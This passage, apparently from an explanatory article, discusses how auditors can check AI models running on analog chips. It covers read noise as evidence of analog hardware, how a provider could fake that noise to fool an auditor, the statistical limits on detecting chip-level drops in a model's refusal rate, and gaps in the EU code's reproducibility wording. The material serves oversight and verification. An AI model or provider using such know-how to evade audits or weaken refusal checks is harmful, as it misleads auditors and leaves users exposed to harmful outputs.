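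Read noise might also help an auditor detect a digital substitute for analog hardware, because the substitute's internal values would usually be identical each time it repeated a workload. But a provider determined to cheat could imitate read noise by adding random numbers, so its presence would be only weak evidence that the hardware is analog.

Without a record for each chip, an auditor can compare a chip only with the average for its production run. At the same error rates as before, the auditor can then reliably detect only changes of at least about 2.9 times the standard deviation between chips, however often the test is repeated. In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, the refusal rate of the noise-trained Phi-3-mini had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between chips, so the auditor could reliably detect only a drop of about 7 points or more. The ordinary version had a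 standard deviation of 6.7 points, which raises the smallest detectable drop to about 20 points.

An auditor who can't identify the cause can still test how often the model refuses harmful requests on that chip. If the refusal rate is 20 percentage points lower than it should be, users are at risk whether the provider changed the model or the chip is bad. Nobody needs to know the cause to decide whether to take the chip out of service, though it matters for assigning blame and deciding whether to rewrite the weights.

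### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's voluntary code defines reproducibility in terms of the same data, code and conditions, but doesn't mention hardware. "Conditions" could include the serving stack, but a developer could also read it as covering only the prompts and settings. Even if the conditions include the serving stack, a developer could reproduce a result perfectly on its own test machines while serving the public from a different stack. An outside auditor with access to the weights could check for this with a method like Token-DiFR if the developer recorded the sampling seed and serving stack for each answer.
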